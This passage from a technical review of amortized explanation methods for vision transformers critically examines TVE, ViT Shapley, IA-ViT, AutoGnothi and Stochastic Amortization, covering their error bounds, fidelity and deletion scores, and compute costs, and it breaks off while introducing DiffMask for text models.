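To obtain training targets, TVE sets the hidden pixels to zero, which is roughly the average colour after normalization, and runs the frozen backbone on the result. The loss is the squared distance between predicted and actual vectors,

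L = ‖ĝ − g‖² + ‖ĥ − h‖²,

averaged over randomly drawn patches. It involves no classes, so the explainer does not depend on any particular task. It also leaves no room for a private code, because the frozen backbone fixes the targets in advance.

The task comes in only when someone wants a map. TVE feeds both predicted vectors into the task's own classifier and subtracts the log probabilities for class y:

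φ̂(z) = ln H(ĝ; y) − ln H(ĥ; y).

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a man, a car and a house. If a car classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.6 from only a neighbourhood showing the car's door and 0.3 from the rest of the image, the neighbourhood's score is ln 0.6 − ln 0.3 = 0.69. A building classifier on the same backbone might give "building" 0.2 from the neighbourhood and 0.8 from the rest, for a score of −1.39. The explainer produces the same two vectors in both cases, and only the last layer differs.

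### Two backgrounds in place of all of them

This score is a shortcut for a more thorough one. Wang and colleagues start from V-information, a measure of how much part of an input helps a given family of models predict the output. For a single model and class, they turn it into the average gain in log probability from adding the neighbourhood to a background B, a set of other patches that are already visible:

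φ(z) = E_B [ ln f(N(z) ∪ B) − ln f(B) ].

This resembles a Shapley value computed on log probabilities. An image has far too many possible backgrounds to try, so TVE keeps only the two extremes, an empty background and the complete rest of the image. The average of the two gains is

½ [ ln f(N(z)) − ln f(∅) + ln f(all) − ln f(all without N(z)) ].

The terms for the empty and the complete image are the same for every patch. TVE drops them along with the factor of ½, which leaves the difference between the two log probabilities. Wang and colleagues also call this a "gap of logit values", but logits are the raw scores before the softmax, and using them could change the map. In a two-class task, a region that raises the raw scores for "cat" and "dog" equally would seem to support "cat" with logits, even though it leaves the probability of "cat" unchanged.

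Dropping the constant terms keeps the patches in the same order but changes what a score of zero means. The table shows the scores for the earlier cat photograph, with each patch as its own neighbourhood. The last column gives the average gain across all four backgrounds, weighted equally.

| Patch | Probability from the patch alone | Probability without it | TVE's score | Average gain over all backgrounds |
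|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 1.35 |
| Whisker | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.51 | 0.84 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.20 | 0 |

The whisker has a negative score although it supports "cat", and the grass scores far below zero although it has no effect. A TVE map is therefore best read as a ranking, ignoring the signs. The misleading signs do not affect deletion and insertion scores.

In this photograph, the two extremes give the same average gain as all four backgrounds, but they fail when a patch matters only against a partly visible background. For example, a classifier might give "cat" 0.9 if at least two of the ear, the whisker and the tail are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The ear alone yields 0.1 and the image without the ear still yields 0.9, so the ear's score is −2.20, the same as the grass's. Averaged over all backgrounds, however, the ear raises the log probability by 1.10, while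 the grass has no effect. A larger neighbourhood could avoid this problem by covering the ear and the whisker together, but any grass between them would then share the credit.

Wang and colleagues checked the approximation on 100 ImageNet photographs by comparing it with an average over 16 or 32 random backgrounds. The two scores rose together for all three models they tried, and they concluded that the approximation does not affect the quality of the maps. That conclusion is too strong, because they give no correlation coefficient, and the approximation could still put many patches in the wrong order even if the two scores are positively related.

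The choice of extremes also makes TVE depend on predictions for nearly empty images, which Covert, Kim and Lee had found unreliable without further training. With a neighbourhood of one patch, g describes an image with 195 of its 196 patches hidden, and TVE has no surrogate trained to handle such images. The logarithm gives these cases extra weight. If hiding a neighbourhood lowers the class probability from 0.99 to 0.95, the second term of the score changes by only 0.04, but if the probability from the neighbourhood alone is 0.10 instead of 0.01, the first term changes by 2.30. The map for a confident classifier may therefore mostly reflect how the classifier responds to isolated fragments.

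### What the error bound assumes

The explainer predicts g and h imperfectly, and Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in the score. They assume that the ratios H(ĝ)/H(g) and H(h)/H(ĥ) both lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Then

|φ̂ − φ| ≤ 2ε / (1 − ε).

In the proof, the error is the sum of the logarithms of these two ratios. Each logarithm is within ε/(1 − ε) of zero, so the error is at most 2ε/(1 − ε), or 0.22 when ε = 0.1. In the worst case for the car example, 0.6 becomes 0.54 and 0.3 becomes 0.33, which lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.48, an error of 0.21.

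The calculation is correct, but the theorem requires the classifier's probabilities to be close, whereas training reduces the distance between feature vectors. Wang and colleagues argue that close feature vectors give close probabilities, and this is the step that most needs proof. It holds in the limit as the explainer's error goes to zero, but with a real explainer, how close the probabilities are depends on the classifier. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a probability of 0.5, and its raw score changes by 10 for each unit along one direction of the feature space. An error of 0.1 in that direction can lower the probability to 0.27. The theorem then requires an ε of 0.46, which raises the bound to 1.7. An error of the same size perpendicular to that direction leaves the probability unchanged.

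For a linear classifier, a bound without the assumption is available:

|φ̂ − φ| ≤ W ( ‖ĝ − g‖ + ‖ĥ − h‖ ),

where W is the largest distance between the weight vector of class y and that of any other class. This version shows why low pretraining loss does not guarantee good maps for every task. The same errors in the features do more harm when the classifier's weights are larger. Both bounds also measure the distance to the two-background score, so they do not cover any error from leaving out the other backgrounds.

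Measuring the error of TVE's explainer would be more informative than bounding it, and is feasible. Computing the exact vectors takes two backbone passes per patch, or 392 passes per image for one neighbourhood size, a small fraction of what KernelSHAP needs. Comparing TVE's maps with the exact maps would show which faults come from the explainer and which from the score, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. The exact calculation also works immediately for any new task or backbone, without an explainer. TVE is faster, which matters much more for thousands of images than for ten.

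### One explainer for each backbone

Wang and colleagues tested TVE on three Base-size backbones. ViT is the standard vision transformer, DeiT is a similar model trained with a method that needs less data, and Swin computes attention within local windows that shift from layer to layer.

The explainer is larger than the Base-size vision transformer. It consists of a masked autoencoder with 12 encoder layers and 8 decoder layers, followed by a chain of 17 smaller blocks that produce the feature vectors. Pretraining took 200,000 steps of 256 images each, or about 40 passes through ImageNet.

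Each backbone appears to have had its own explainer. The feature vectors have 768 numbers for ViT and DeiT but 1,024 for Swin, so one output layer could not serve all three. Even ViT and DeiT features can mean different things, and the loss ties each explainer to one backbone's features. The claim that TVE transfers therefore rests on using each explainer for several tasks, not on the number of backbones.

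Those tasks are close to ImageNet. ImageNette consists of ten ImageNet classes, and the explainer may already have been trained on many of its photographs during pretraining. Cats-vs-dogs has 25,000 training photographs of animals that ImageNet covers in many breeds. CIFAR-10 differs from ImageNet more in its images than in its classes, which include ships, airplanes and automobiles. Its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so when they are enlarged to the usual 224 by 224, each patch covers little more than two original pixels in each direction. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to tasks within the range of the pretraining data.

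### Fidelity⁺ and Fidelity⁻

The tests use two scores. Let S be the patches that the map ranks highest. For one image,

Fidelity⁺ = f(all) − f(all without S), Fidelity⁻ = f(all) − f(S),

where f is the target model's probability for the class it predicted. Fidelity⁺ is the drop in probability when the top patches disappear, so a high value is good. Fidelity⁻ is the drop when only the top patches remain, so a low value is good. Wang and colleagues average both over all sizes of S, from no patches to all of them, and over the test images.

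After this averaging, Fidelity⁺ is the original probability minus the deletion score, and Fidelity⁻ is the original probability minus the insertion score. For the cat photograph, the best ranking had a deletion score of 0.17 and an insertion score of 0.77. Subtracting each from the original probability of 0.9 gives a Fidelity⁺ of 0.73 and a Fidelity⁻ of 0.13.

A map that ranks patches randomly has equal Fidelity⁺ and Fidelity⁻ on average, whatever the model and dataset, because both tests then leave random sets of patches visible and the average probability over all sizes is the same. The amount by which Fidelity⁺ exceeds Fidelity⁻ therefore indicates how much better than random a map is.

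The individual scores are hard to compare between datasets. When the input provides no evidence, a classifier with two classes often gives a probability of about 0.5, while one with ten classes can give about 0.1. This may be why the same method scores much lower on Cats-vs-dogs than on CIFAR-10.

### The comparison with a transferred ViT Shapley

Wang and colleagues compared TVE with a ViT Shapley explainer that they trained on ImageNet and applied to the three datasets without further training. A third method, TVE-H_g, uses TVE's explainer but replaces the task's classifier with a general ImageNet classifier. Each table cell lists Fidelity⁺, then Fidelity⁻.

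| Backbone and dataset | Transferred ViT Shapley | TVE with ImageNet classifier | TVE with the task's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, Cats-vs-dogs | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.09 |
| ViT, ImageNette | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.33 / 0.19 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.31 |
| Swin, Cats-vs-dogs | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.09 |
| Swin, ImageNette | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.29 / 0.24 | 0.29 / 0.22 |
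| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.31 / 0.24 |
| DeiT, Cats-vs-dogs | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.08 |
| DeiT, ImageNette | 0.22 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.24 |
| DeiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.30 / 0.22 |

TVE beats the transferred ViT Shapley on both scores in every row. On ImageNette with ViT, for example, its Fidelity⁺ is 0.33 ± 0.16, compared with 0.25 ± 0.13. Wang and colleagues do not define these spreads, which are large. If they are standard deviations between images, they mainly show that some predictions are easier to destroy than others, and the averages are much more certain than the spreads suggest. Even with only 100 test images, a difference of 0.08 would be about four times its standard error. If they are standard deviations between training runs, the difference could easily be chance.

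More surprisingly, ViT Shapley did no better than a random order would in seven of the nine rows, where its Fidelity⁺ is no higher than its Fidelity⁻. Covert and colleagues' own explainer for ImageNette clearly beat a random order, but they trained it for that dataset and tested it with a surrogate. The failure on ImageNette cannot be due to new classes, because an explainer trained on ImageNet already has an output for each of ImageNette's ten classes.

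One possible cause is how the classes were matched. ViT Shapley outputs one map for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so using it on other datasets requires choosing which map explains "dog" in Cats-vs-dogs or "ship" in CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues do not describe how they chose. For "dog", they could have averaged the maps for all dog breeds or used the map for the most probable breed. If they used the output with the same number as the new class, most of the maps would explain unrelated classes, even on ImageNette.

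The test also favours TVE because the fidelity scores are computed on images with pixels set to zero, the kind TVE learns from. ViT Shapley normally learns from a surrogate that hides patches by attention masking instead. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that TVE's approach transfers better than a well-adapted ViT Shapley would. TVE's own Fidelity⁺ exceeds its Fidelity⁻ in all nine rows, by 0.05 to 0.14, which is better evidence for TVE.

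### How much the task's classifier contributes

TVE-H_g helps show what transfers to a new task because it computes its maps with an ImageNet classifier instead of the classifier being explained. Its Fidelity⁺ still exceeds its Fidelity⁻ by 0.05 on average over the nine rows, compared with 0.08 for the full method. About two thirds of TVE's advantage over a random order therefore requires no knowledge of the new task. On CIFAR-10 with DeiT, TVE-H_g has a higher Fidelity⁺ than the full method, 0.32 compared with 0.30.

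This is plausible for photographs that show one main object. Any map that highlights the dog will do reasonably well for a classifier that recognizes dogs, just as the classifier-agnostic maps of Żołna, Geras and Cho worked for many networks. The photograph with the man, the car and the house is harder because different tasks need different maps of the same image. Wang and colleagues use this example to motivate the method but do not test fidelity on several tasks that share the same images.

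The ablations agree with the table. Average fidelity over the three datasets fell when the explainer was not pretrained and when the general classifier replaced the task's classifier. The first result is not very informative, because an explainer without pretraining has random weights, so its feature vectors contain no information about the backbone. The second is more relevant because it shows that the task's classifier improves the maps, though not always by much.

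### When fine-tuning changes the backbone

Wang and colleagues also explained a ViT whose backbone and classifier they had both retrained, on ImageNette and on Cats-vs-dogs. They compared the unchanged pretrained explainer, the same explainer after one pass through the new dataset, and a new explainer trained from scratch for one pass.

The unchanged explainer did about as well as the updated one and much better than the new one. The new explainer is a weak baseline, since one pass through a small dataset is very little training compared with 40 passes through ImageNet. The comparison with the updated explainer is more meaningful and suggests that pretraining can remain useful after some change in the backbone.

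It is unclear how much full retraining changed the backbone. On ImageNette, the ViT's accuracy was 99.3% whether Wang and colleagues retrained the whole model or only the classifier. On Cats-vs-dogs, it was 99.5% with full retraining and 99.6% with only the classifier retrained. The old features were already sufficient for both tasks. On CIFAR-10, full retraining raised accuracy from 92.2% to 98.9%, so the features probably changed in ways that mattered for the task. Testing the unchanged explainer on CIFAR-10 would have been more demanding, but Wang and colleagues did not include that test.

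### Other methods and less familiar images

TVE also beat most methods that explain each image separately, but it usually didn't beat all of them on both scores. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions on randomly masked copies of the image, had a better Fidelity⁺ than TVE for DeiT on CIFAR-10 but a worse Fidelity⁻. KernelSHAP was similar to TVE on Fidelity⁻.

Wang and colleagues ran these competing methods with very few masked images. They used 50 per image for RISE, compared with 8,000 in earlier tests on vision transformers, and 25 each for LIME and KernelSHAP, which is too few to determine separate scores for 196 patches. The results on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, were as follows.

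| Method | Fidelity⁺ | Fidelity⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVE | 0.386 | 0.311 | 0.075 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.364 | 0.321 | 0.043 |
| LIME | 0.355 | 0.337 | 0.018 |
| RISE | 0.354 | 0.348 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.352 | 0.372 | −0.020 |

RISE is barely distinguishable from a random order here, so the table shows TVE's advantage over versions of these methods that were given too little computation. The speed comparison, by contrast, understates TVE's advantage. In a test on ImageNet, TVE produced 102 maps per second and RISE produced 6, but with 8,000 masks RISE would have been about 160 times slower than that.

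Wang and colleagues trained the explainer fully on the MURA X-rays, the only dataset clearly unlike ImageNet. TVE then scored 0.174 on Fidelity⁺ and 0.099 on Fidelity⁻. LIME did slightly better on both, with 0.176 and 0.095, but TVE was more than 20 times faster. Because the explainer was trained on the X-rays, this experiment does not test transfer, and a hospital with a new kind of scan should expect to repeat the training.

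Wang and colleagues also used an explainer pretrained on ViT features to explain ResNet-50, a convolutional network. It matched LIME and RISE on Fidelity⁺, where all three scored 0.35, and beat them on Fidelity⁻, scoring 0.21 compared with 0.29 for LIME and 0.34 for RISE. ResNet-50's classifier takes vectors of 2,048 numbers and cannot process the explainer's vectors of 768, so the maps presumably came from a classifier for ViT features. If so, they show evidence that both networks can use, but not how ResNet-50 uses it. Schinagl and colleagues later tested transfer between two vision transformers more directly.

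Wang and colleagues use explanation maps for an image of a ship to illustrate how TVE could help people understand a model. The maps for Swin and DeiT highlight the bow, while the map for ViT highlights the keel. The researchers interpret this as a difference between the models, but it could equally be a difference between the separately trained explainers. No users took part, so the example does not show whether such maps improve understanding.

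### Moving the ability to explain into the target model

*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) starts from a vision transformer trained to produce both predictions and attribution maps. It transfers this ability to ordinary classifiers by task arithmetic, which adds the difference between two sets of trained weights to another model. The target model can then explain its own predictions without a separate explainer.

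For comparison, the paper also trained an amortized explainer with the same backbone and supervision, then applied it to ten new tasks without adapting it. Its maps beat random ones in 38 of 40 faithfulness comparisons, so some of what it had learned carried over. But the models produced by task arithmetic agreed with the reference maps better than the explainer did in 37 of 40 comparisons. The explainer's own classification accuracy on the new tasks was only 0.3% to 11%, so a second model had to supply the predictions. The explainer's maps therefore did not reflect how that second model reached its predictions, whereas TVE at least passes its features through the classifier it is explaining.

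## 2023–2025: Smaller explainers attached to the model

The explainers in TVE and ViT Shapley are both larger than the vision transformers they explain. For a Base-size model with 85.8 million parameters, ViT Shapley trains a surrogate of the same size and then an explainer with 104.7 million parameters. Getting both a prediction and a map requires storing two networks and running both on every image. *Gnothi Seauton* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than TVE, reports that running both takes 94.9 milliseconds per image.

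A separate explainer duplicates much of the classifier's computation, because both networks compute similar features from the same image. IA-ViT and AutoGnothi avoid this by giving the explainer the classifier's features. IA-ViT trains the classifier and the explainer together, while AutoGnothi leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches a small explainer to it.

### IA-ViT: training the classifier to be explained

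In *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer*, Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed that the final patch tokens, which a standard vision transformer discards, also contain evidence for the class. In their model, IA-ViT, a feature extractor with the usual 12 layers produces the tokens, and a predictor classifies the image from the class token. An interpreter passes the 196 patch tokens through one more attention layer, with a single head, and makes its own class prediction. This layer's attention weights serve as the attribution map.

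All three parts learn together from the loss

L = β · L_ce + (1 − β) · (L_kd + L_reg),

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. L_ce is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, applied to the predictor. L_kd trains the interpreter to reproduce the predictor's probabilities instead of the correct labels. If the predictor gives a photograph of a dog 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the interpreter should make the same mistake. L_reg pulls the interpreter's attention weights towards those of the class token in the extractor's last layer, averaged over the heads.

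Neither of the last two terms guarantees a faithful map. The interpreter can match the predictor's probabilities even if it relies on the whisker and the predictor relies on the ear. L_reg measures the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two collections of maps and is zero when both follow the same distribution. It does not compare the maps image by image, so exchanging the interpreter's maps between two photographs in a batch would leave L_reg unchanged. The interpreter also does not produce a separate map for each class.

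The table compares IA-ViT with an ordinary vision transformer. The last two columns show deletion and insertion, in that order. AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients, performed best of the four methods that Qiang and colleagues applied to the ordinary model.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, IA-ViT | AGCAM on the ordinary model | IA-ViT's own map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.93% | 97.51% | 0.284 / 0.653 | 0.248 / 0.708 |
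| STL-10 | 99.31% | 97.73% | 0.366 / 0.612 | 0.325 / 0.644 |
| Dog&Cat | 99.72% | 98.82% | 0.616 / 0.874 | 0.623 / 0.878 |
| CelebA | 96.87% | 96.16% | 0.651 / 0.837 | 0.598 / 0.872 |

IA-ViT has the better score in seven of the eight comparisons. But the two columns are for maps of different classifiers, and deletion and insertion scores depend on how the classifier reacts to missing pixels as well as on the map. Running AGCAM on IA-ViT would have separated the two effects.

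Qiang and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy minor, at 1.16% on average relative to the ordinary model. But the error rate more than doubled on CIFAR-10, from 1.07% to 2.49% of images, and roughly quadrupled on Dog&Cat, from 0.28% to 1.18%.

Most of this loss of accuracy seems to come from L_reg, the term that improves the maps. Without L_reg, accuracy on Dog&Cat recovered to 99.60%, but deletion worsened from 0.623 to 0.726 and insertion from 0.878 to 0.840. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, accuracy without L_reg was 97.07%, slightly above the ordinary model's, and the map again got worse on both scores.

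In another experiment, where the task was to predict hair colour in CelebA, IA-ViT's predictions depended less on gender than the ordinary model's. One measure of the gap between men and women fell from 12.95 to 9.81, and another from 8.69 to 5.76. Qiang and colleagues reasonably present this as an improvement, but it is a problem for anyone checking whether a classifier already in use is biased, because IA-ViT's maps would describe a less biased replacement. Joint training suits a developer who can still choose the model and accept some extra errors, but it cannot explain a model that someone else has already trained.

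### AutoGnothi: a narrow branch beside a frozen model

*Gnothi Seauton* introduced AutoGnothi in 2024. The method keeps the target model frozen and adds a side network with the same number of attention layers, each of which takes as input the tokens from the matching layer of the target model. For ImageNette, a small projection first compresses every token from 768 numbers to 96. A layer one-eighth as wide needs only about 1/64 of the weights, because its weight matrices shrink in both dimensions. After the last layer, three fully connected layers turn each patch's token into one score per class.

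Training follows the same two stages as ViT Shapley, with the same losses. The first stage trains one side network as the surrogate, and the second trains another as the explainer, starting from the surrogate's weights. Gradients never pass through the target model, and its weights and predictions don't change. After training, one pass through the target model and the attached explainer gives both the prediction and the map.

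Wang, Tang and colleagues call the result "self-interpretable", which is generous because a separately trained branch predicts the map, rather than the target model's own computation producing it. As with ViT Shapley, the branch learns from a surrogate that may rely on different patches than the target model does. The paper's two theorems don't solve this problem. One repeats ViT Shapley's error bound, which does not show that such a narrow network can get near the minimum loss. The other implies that enough training brings the surrogate's divergence from the full-image predictions to zero, but even an ideal surrogate often cannot achieve this.

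### What the savings include

For a Base-size vision transformer on ImageNette, Wang, Tang and colleagues give the following costs.

| Cost | Full-size explainer | AutoGnothi | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters in the explainer | 104.7 million | 2.4 million | 98% |
| Memory for training the explainer | 1,600 MB | 367 MB | 77% |
| Parameters needed for prediction and map | 190.5 million | 88.2 million | 54% |
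| Operations for prediction and map | 74.9 billion | 34.7 billion | 54% |
| Time for prediction and map | 94.9 ms | 52.9 ms | 44% |

The savings vary with the task. On the MURA X-rays, where the side network is only four times narrower than the target model, it has 93% fewer trained parameters and needs 72% less memory than the full-size explainer.

The memory figures are calculated for a batch of one image, not measured. They closely fit 4 bytes for every frozen weight and 16 for every trained one, because each trained weight is stored with its gradient and two running averages for the optimizer. This leaves only about 2 MB for the intermediate results that training keeps for the backward pass. In practice, these results take far more and grow with the batch size, so the real saving could differ noticeably from 77%. AutoGnothi should reduce this memory use too, because it needs no backward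 pass through the target model.

AutoGnothi may reduce training time less than it reduces memory use. The surrogate branch uses the target model's features for each masked image, so every new mask still requires a forward pass through the whole frozen model. The saving at inference applies when someone needs both the prediction and the map. Someone who already has the predictions and only needs maps would run ViT Shapley's explainer alone, so AutoGnothi would save much less.

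Small branches would suit the hospital that uses one backbone for ten tasks. If the backbone stays frozen, ten AutoGnothi explainers would add about 24 million parameters, compared with more than a billion for ten full-size explainers. But the hospital would still have to train a surrogate and an explainer for each task, which TVE avoids. An AutoGnothi branch also takes its input from the internal layers of one model, so it is not obvious how to transfer it to another.

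### Freezing compared with joint training

*Gnothi Seauton* also tests joint training on ImageNette. A version called Duo trains one backbone for both prediction and explanation. Its accuracy was 4 percentage points lower, and its maps were worse, with insertion down 0.041 and deletion up 0.142. During training, the gradients for the two tasks often conflicted, so a step that improved the maps could harm the predictions.

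A version called Froyo freezes the backbone and trains only an explanation head on its final features. This preserved accuracy, but explanation quality dropped, with insertion falling by 0.038 and deletion rising by 0.141. AutoGnothi also freezes the backbone, so its better result probably comes from using features from every layer instead of only the last.

If these differences are relative to AutoGnothi, both alternatives have deletion scores of about 0.94, hardly better than the 0.958 of a random order. Such poor maps suggest that neither version trained well, so Duo's 4-point loss in accuracy may overstate the loss that joint training necessarily causes. IA-ViT lost between 0.7 and 1.6 points, although on other datasets and with a different kind of explainer. In both experiments, training the model to explain itself made it a less accurate classifier, which cannot happen when the model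 is frozen.

### Map quality compared with a full-size explainer

Wang, Tang and colleagues retrained ViT Shapley for the comparison. The table lists their insertion scores first, then their deletion scores. For Yelp reviews, the target model is BERT, a text transformer, and the explainers score words instead of patches.

| Target model and data | ViT Shapley, retrained | AutoGnothi |
|---|---|---|
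| Base-size, ImageNette | 0.984 / 0.812 | 0.987 / 0.795 |
| Large, ImageNette | 0.984 / 0.765 | 0.984 / 0.657 |
| Base-size, MURA, abnormal X-rays | 0.932 / 0.420 | 0.929 / 0.412 |
| Base-size, MURA, normal X-rays | 0.452 / 0.054 | 0.456 / 0.058 |
| Base-size, 37 cat and dog breeds | 0.942 / 0.496 | 0.938 / 0.489 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 0.962 / 0.173 | 0.959 / 0.100 |

Most of the differences are small, and neither method is consistently ahead. On the pet breeds, for instance, the two deletion scores differ by 0.007, while the scores of individual images vary by about 0.24 across only 300 test images. AutoGnothi's lead in deletion is much larger for the Large model and for Yelp, too large to be chance variation between test examples.

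But these leads may not come from better maps, because each explainer seems to have been scored with its own surrogate. The paper says the "corresponding surrogate" makes the predictions for masked inputs. A surrogate that loses confidence sooner as patches are removed gives a lower deletion score, even if the map is the same.

An experiment with side networks of different widths makes this a serious possibility. The deletion score improved from 0.795 for the standard side network, which is eight times narrower than the target model, to 0.620 at 16 times narrower and 0.555 at 32 times. Insertion got worse over the same steps, from 0.987 to 0.972 to 0.952. A simple explanation for both changes is that the smallest explainer's equally small surrogate was less confident about all incomplete images, which lowers both scores. It would be odd if the smallest explainer were really the best at finding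 the important patches. Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the smallest networks explain worse, but the deletion scores alone would support the opposite conclusion.

Comparing the explanations with accurate Shapley values, as Covert, Kim and Lee did for ViT Shapley, would avoid much of this difficulty, but *Gnothi Seauton* relies on insertion and deletion tests. It is fair to conclude only that a much smaller explainer performs about as well on these tests.

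### One method, two deletion scores

The retrained ViT Shapley scored 0.812 for deletion on ImageNette, while Covert and colleagues originally reported 0.691 for the same method, dataset and model size. The difference of 0.121 is larger than ViT Shapley's original lead over its best competitor. The retrained version also scored higher than the original on MURA (0.420 versus 0.307) and on the pet breeds (0.496 versus 0.388).

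The training settings are a likely cause. Each training step for the original explainer used 64 images with 32 masks each, and the learning rate was at most 0.0001. The retrained explainer used two images with 16 masks each and a learning rate of 0.00001. Both were trained for 100 passes through the data, so the retrained explainer was trained on half as many masks in total, and its smaller batches made each step much noisier. The architecture is probably not the cause, because the original design also requires 104.7 million parameters.

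However, methods without a trained explainer also scored worse in the newer paper, and an explainer's training settings cannot affect those methods. The table shows how far each method's deletion score on ImageNette was below the score for a random order.

| Method | Original score | Newer score | Original lead over random | Newer lead over random | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.812 | 0.260 | 0.146 | 56% |
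| LRP | 0.779 | 0.839 | 0.172 | 0.119 | 69% |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.091 | 0.063 | 69% |
| Last layer's attention | 0.793 | 0.852 | 0.158 | 0.106 | 67% |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.958 | – | – | – |

The three untrained methods each kept about two thirds of their lead. If ViT Shapley had kept the same share, its new score would have been about 0.78. By this rough estimate, about 0.09 of the gap comes from the classifier and surrogate behind the scores, and only 0.03 from a weaker explainer. On MURA, ViT Shapley kept 74% of its lead, the same share as LRP, so the explainer's training may have made no difference there.

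It is less clear why the newer models respond differently to missing patches. *Gnothi Seauton* describes training its classifiers with a squared-error loss instead of the usual cross-entropy, which could affect how quickly their confidence falls. Nobody has repeated the experiment while changing one setting at a time.

Whether AutoGnothi comes out ahead depends on the baseline. Its deletion score of 0.795 (lower is better) beats the retrained ViT Shapley's 0.812 but is slightly worse than the estimated 0.78, so a better-trained competitor might have beaten it. Comparing 0.795 directly with the original 0.691 would wrongly suggest that AutoGnothi is far worse than ViT Shapley. Deletion scores from different papers are not comparable even when the dataset, architecture and masking method match. Including a random order in each paper isn't enough to correct for the differences, since the random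 order's score hardly changed here. A fixed method such as LRP is a better reference point, and scoring all maps with the same published classifier and surrogate would be better still.

### Learning from cheap, noisy estimates

A smaller explainer saves memory, but training it still requires many predictions on masked images. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for the most efficient way to use these predictions. Their method computes a rough Shapley estimate for each training image, then trains an explainer to predict these estimates by ordinary regression. Earlier methods of this kind used exact or nearly exact values, which take too much computation for large datasets.

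Training on wrong answers can work because of how squared error behaves. For a predicted score p,

average of (p − estimate)² = (p − average estimate)² + variance of the estimates.

Suppose the cat's ear has a Shapley value of 0.5, and a fast, approximate method estimates it as 0.3 half the time and 0.7 the other half. The variance of 0.04 doesn't depend on the explainer's prediction, so the loss is lowest when the explainer predicts 0.5, the correct value. If the method instead gives 0.5 and 0.9 equally often, the loss is lowest at 0.7, and more training will not remove the error of 0.2. The explainer can therefore learn from very noisy estimates, as long as they are unbiased, meaning correct on average.

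Each training image has only one estimate, so the averaging has to happen across similar images. Nothing in an image indicates whether its estimate is too high or too low, so the explainer predicts best by learning what similar images have in common. An explainer that memorized the estimates would reproduce their noise. Noise also slows learning. For a linear model, Covert and colleagues proved a bound on the remaining excess loss that grows with the variance of the estimates and is inversely proportional to the number of training steps.

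They tested this on ImageNette with a Base-size vision transformer as the explainer and used KernelSHAP with a million masked inputs per image as the reference. Even when its training estimates used only 512 masked inputs per image, the explainer's maps were clearly more accurate than those estimates. Its error was similar to KernelSHAP's with 10,000 to 40,000 masked inputs, although the training estimates used about a tenth as many. The explainer also worked on new images. The results were poor when the estimates came from SGD-Shapley, a method with a known bias, as the theory predicts.

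A fair comparison has to include the computation used to train the explainer. Covert and colleagues gave KernelSHAP 2,440 masked inputs per image when it worked alone, and 2,257 when an explainer learned from its estimates, to offset the computation used for training. The explainer had lower error for every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with the number of images. This lowers the number of images needed to make training an explainer worthwhile, at least for someone who wants Shapley values.

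The saving is relative to explaining each image separately, not to ViT Shapley. With equal computation, the new method was about as accurate as training with FastSHAP's loss, which ViT Shapley also uses. Its main advantage is that it works with any unbiased estimate and needs no special loss. It also improved on noisy estimates for LIME and for Banzhaf values, which are similar to Shapley values but weight all sets of patches equally. Learning was harder in these cases because the size of the scores varied more between images.

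Training can still fail if the estimates are very noisy, and Covert and colleagues note that it is hard to know in advance how much computation the estimates need for a given accuracy. A developer could find out by computing accurate values for a small set of test images, although doing this with KernelSHAP is slow for a vision transformer.

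## 2020–2026: Explainers for text and language models

Text transformers had trained explainers before vision transformers did, and VISION DIFFMASK adapts a 2020 method for words. Words are harder to hide than image patches because they cannot be blurred, and removing one may leave a sentence that nobody would write. Language models pose a further difficulty because they output a whole text instead of a class, so an explainer has to score earlier words by their influence on later ones.

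Most explainers for text learn from how the target model's output changes when words are removed, but one learns from words that people or another AI model marked as important.

### DiffMask: which words each layer can do without

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) showed in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that explaining a text classifier by searching for the fewest words that preserve its prediction can mislead. They trained a small network to decide whether a row of digits contains more of one digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s. For the row 8, 3, 8, 1, 8, the search keeps a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer. But the network was right more than 99% of the time, which required counting all the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. An input can be unnecessary once the answer is known, even though the model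 used it to find the answer.

Their method, DiffMask, attaches a small classifier to every layer of the frozen target model. Each classifier receives a word's hidden vector at that layer, along with the word's input vector, and votes to keep the word (1) or hide it (0). A single vote to hide is enough, so the mask for word i after layer ℓ is the product

zᵢ = vᵢ⁽⁰⁾ × vᵢ⁽¹⁾ × … × vᵢ⁽ˡ⁾.

DiffMask replaces the hidden words with a trained baseline vector, the same one everywhere, and runs the target model again. Training looks for the smallest number of kept words for which

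D(original prediction ‖ prediction from kept words) ≤ m.

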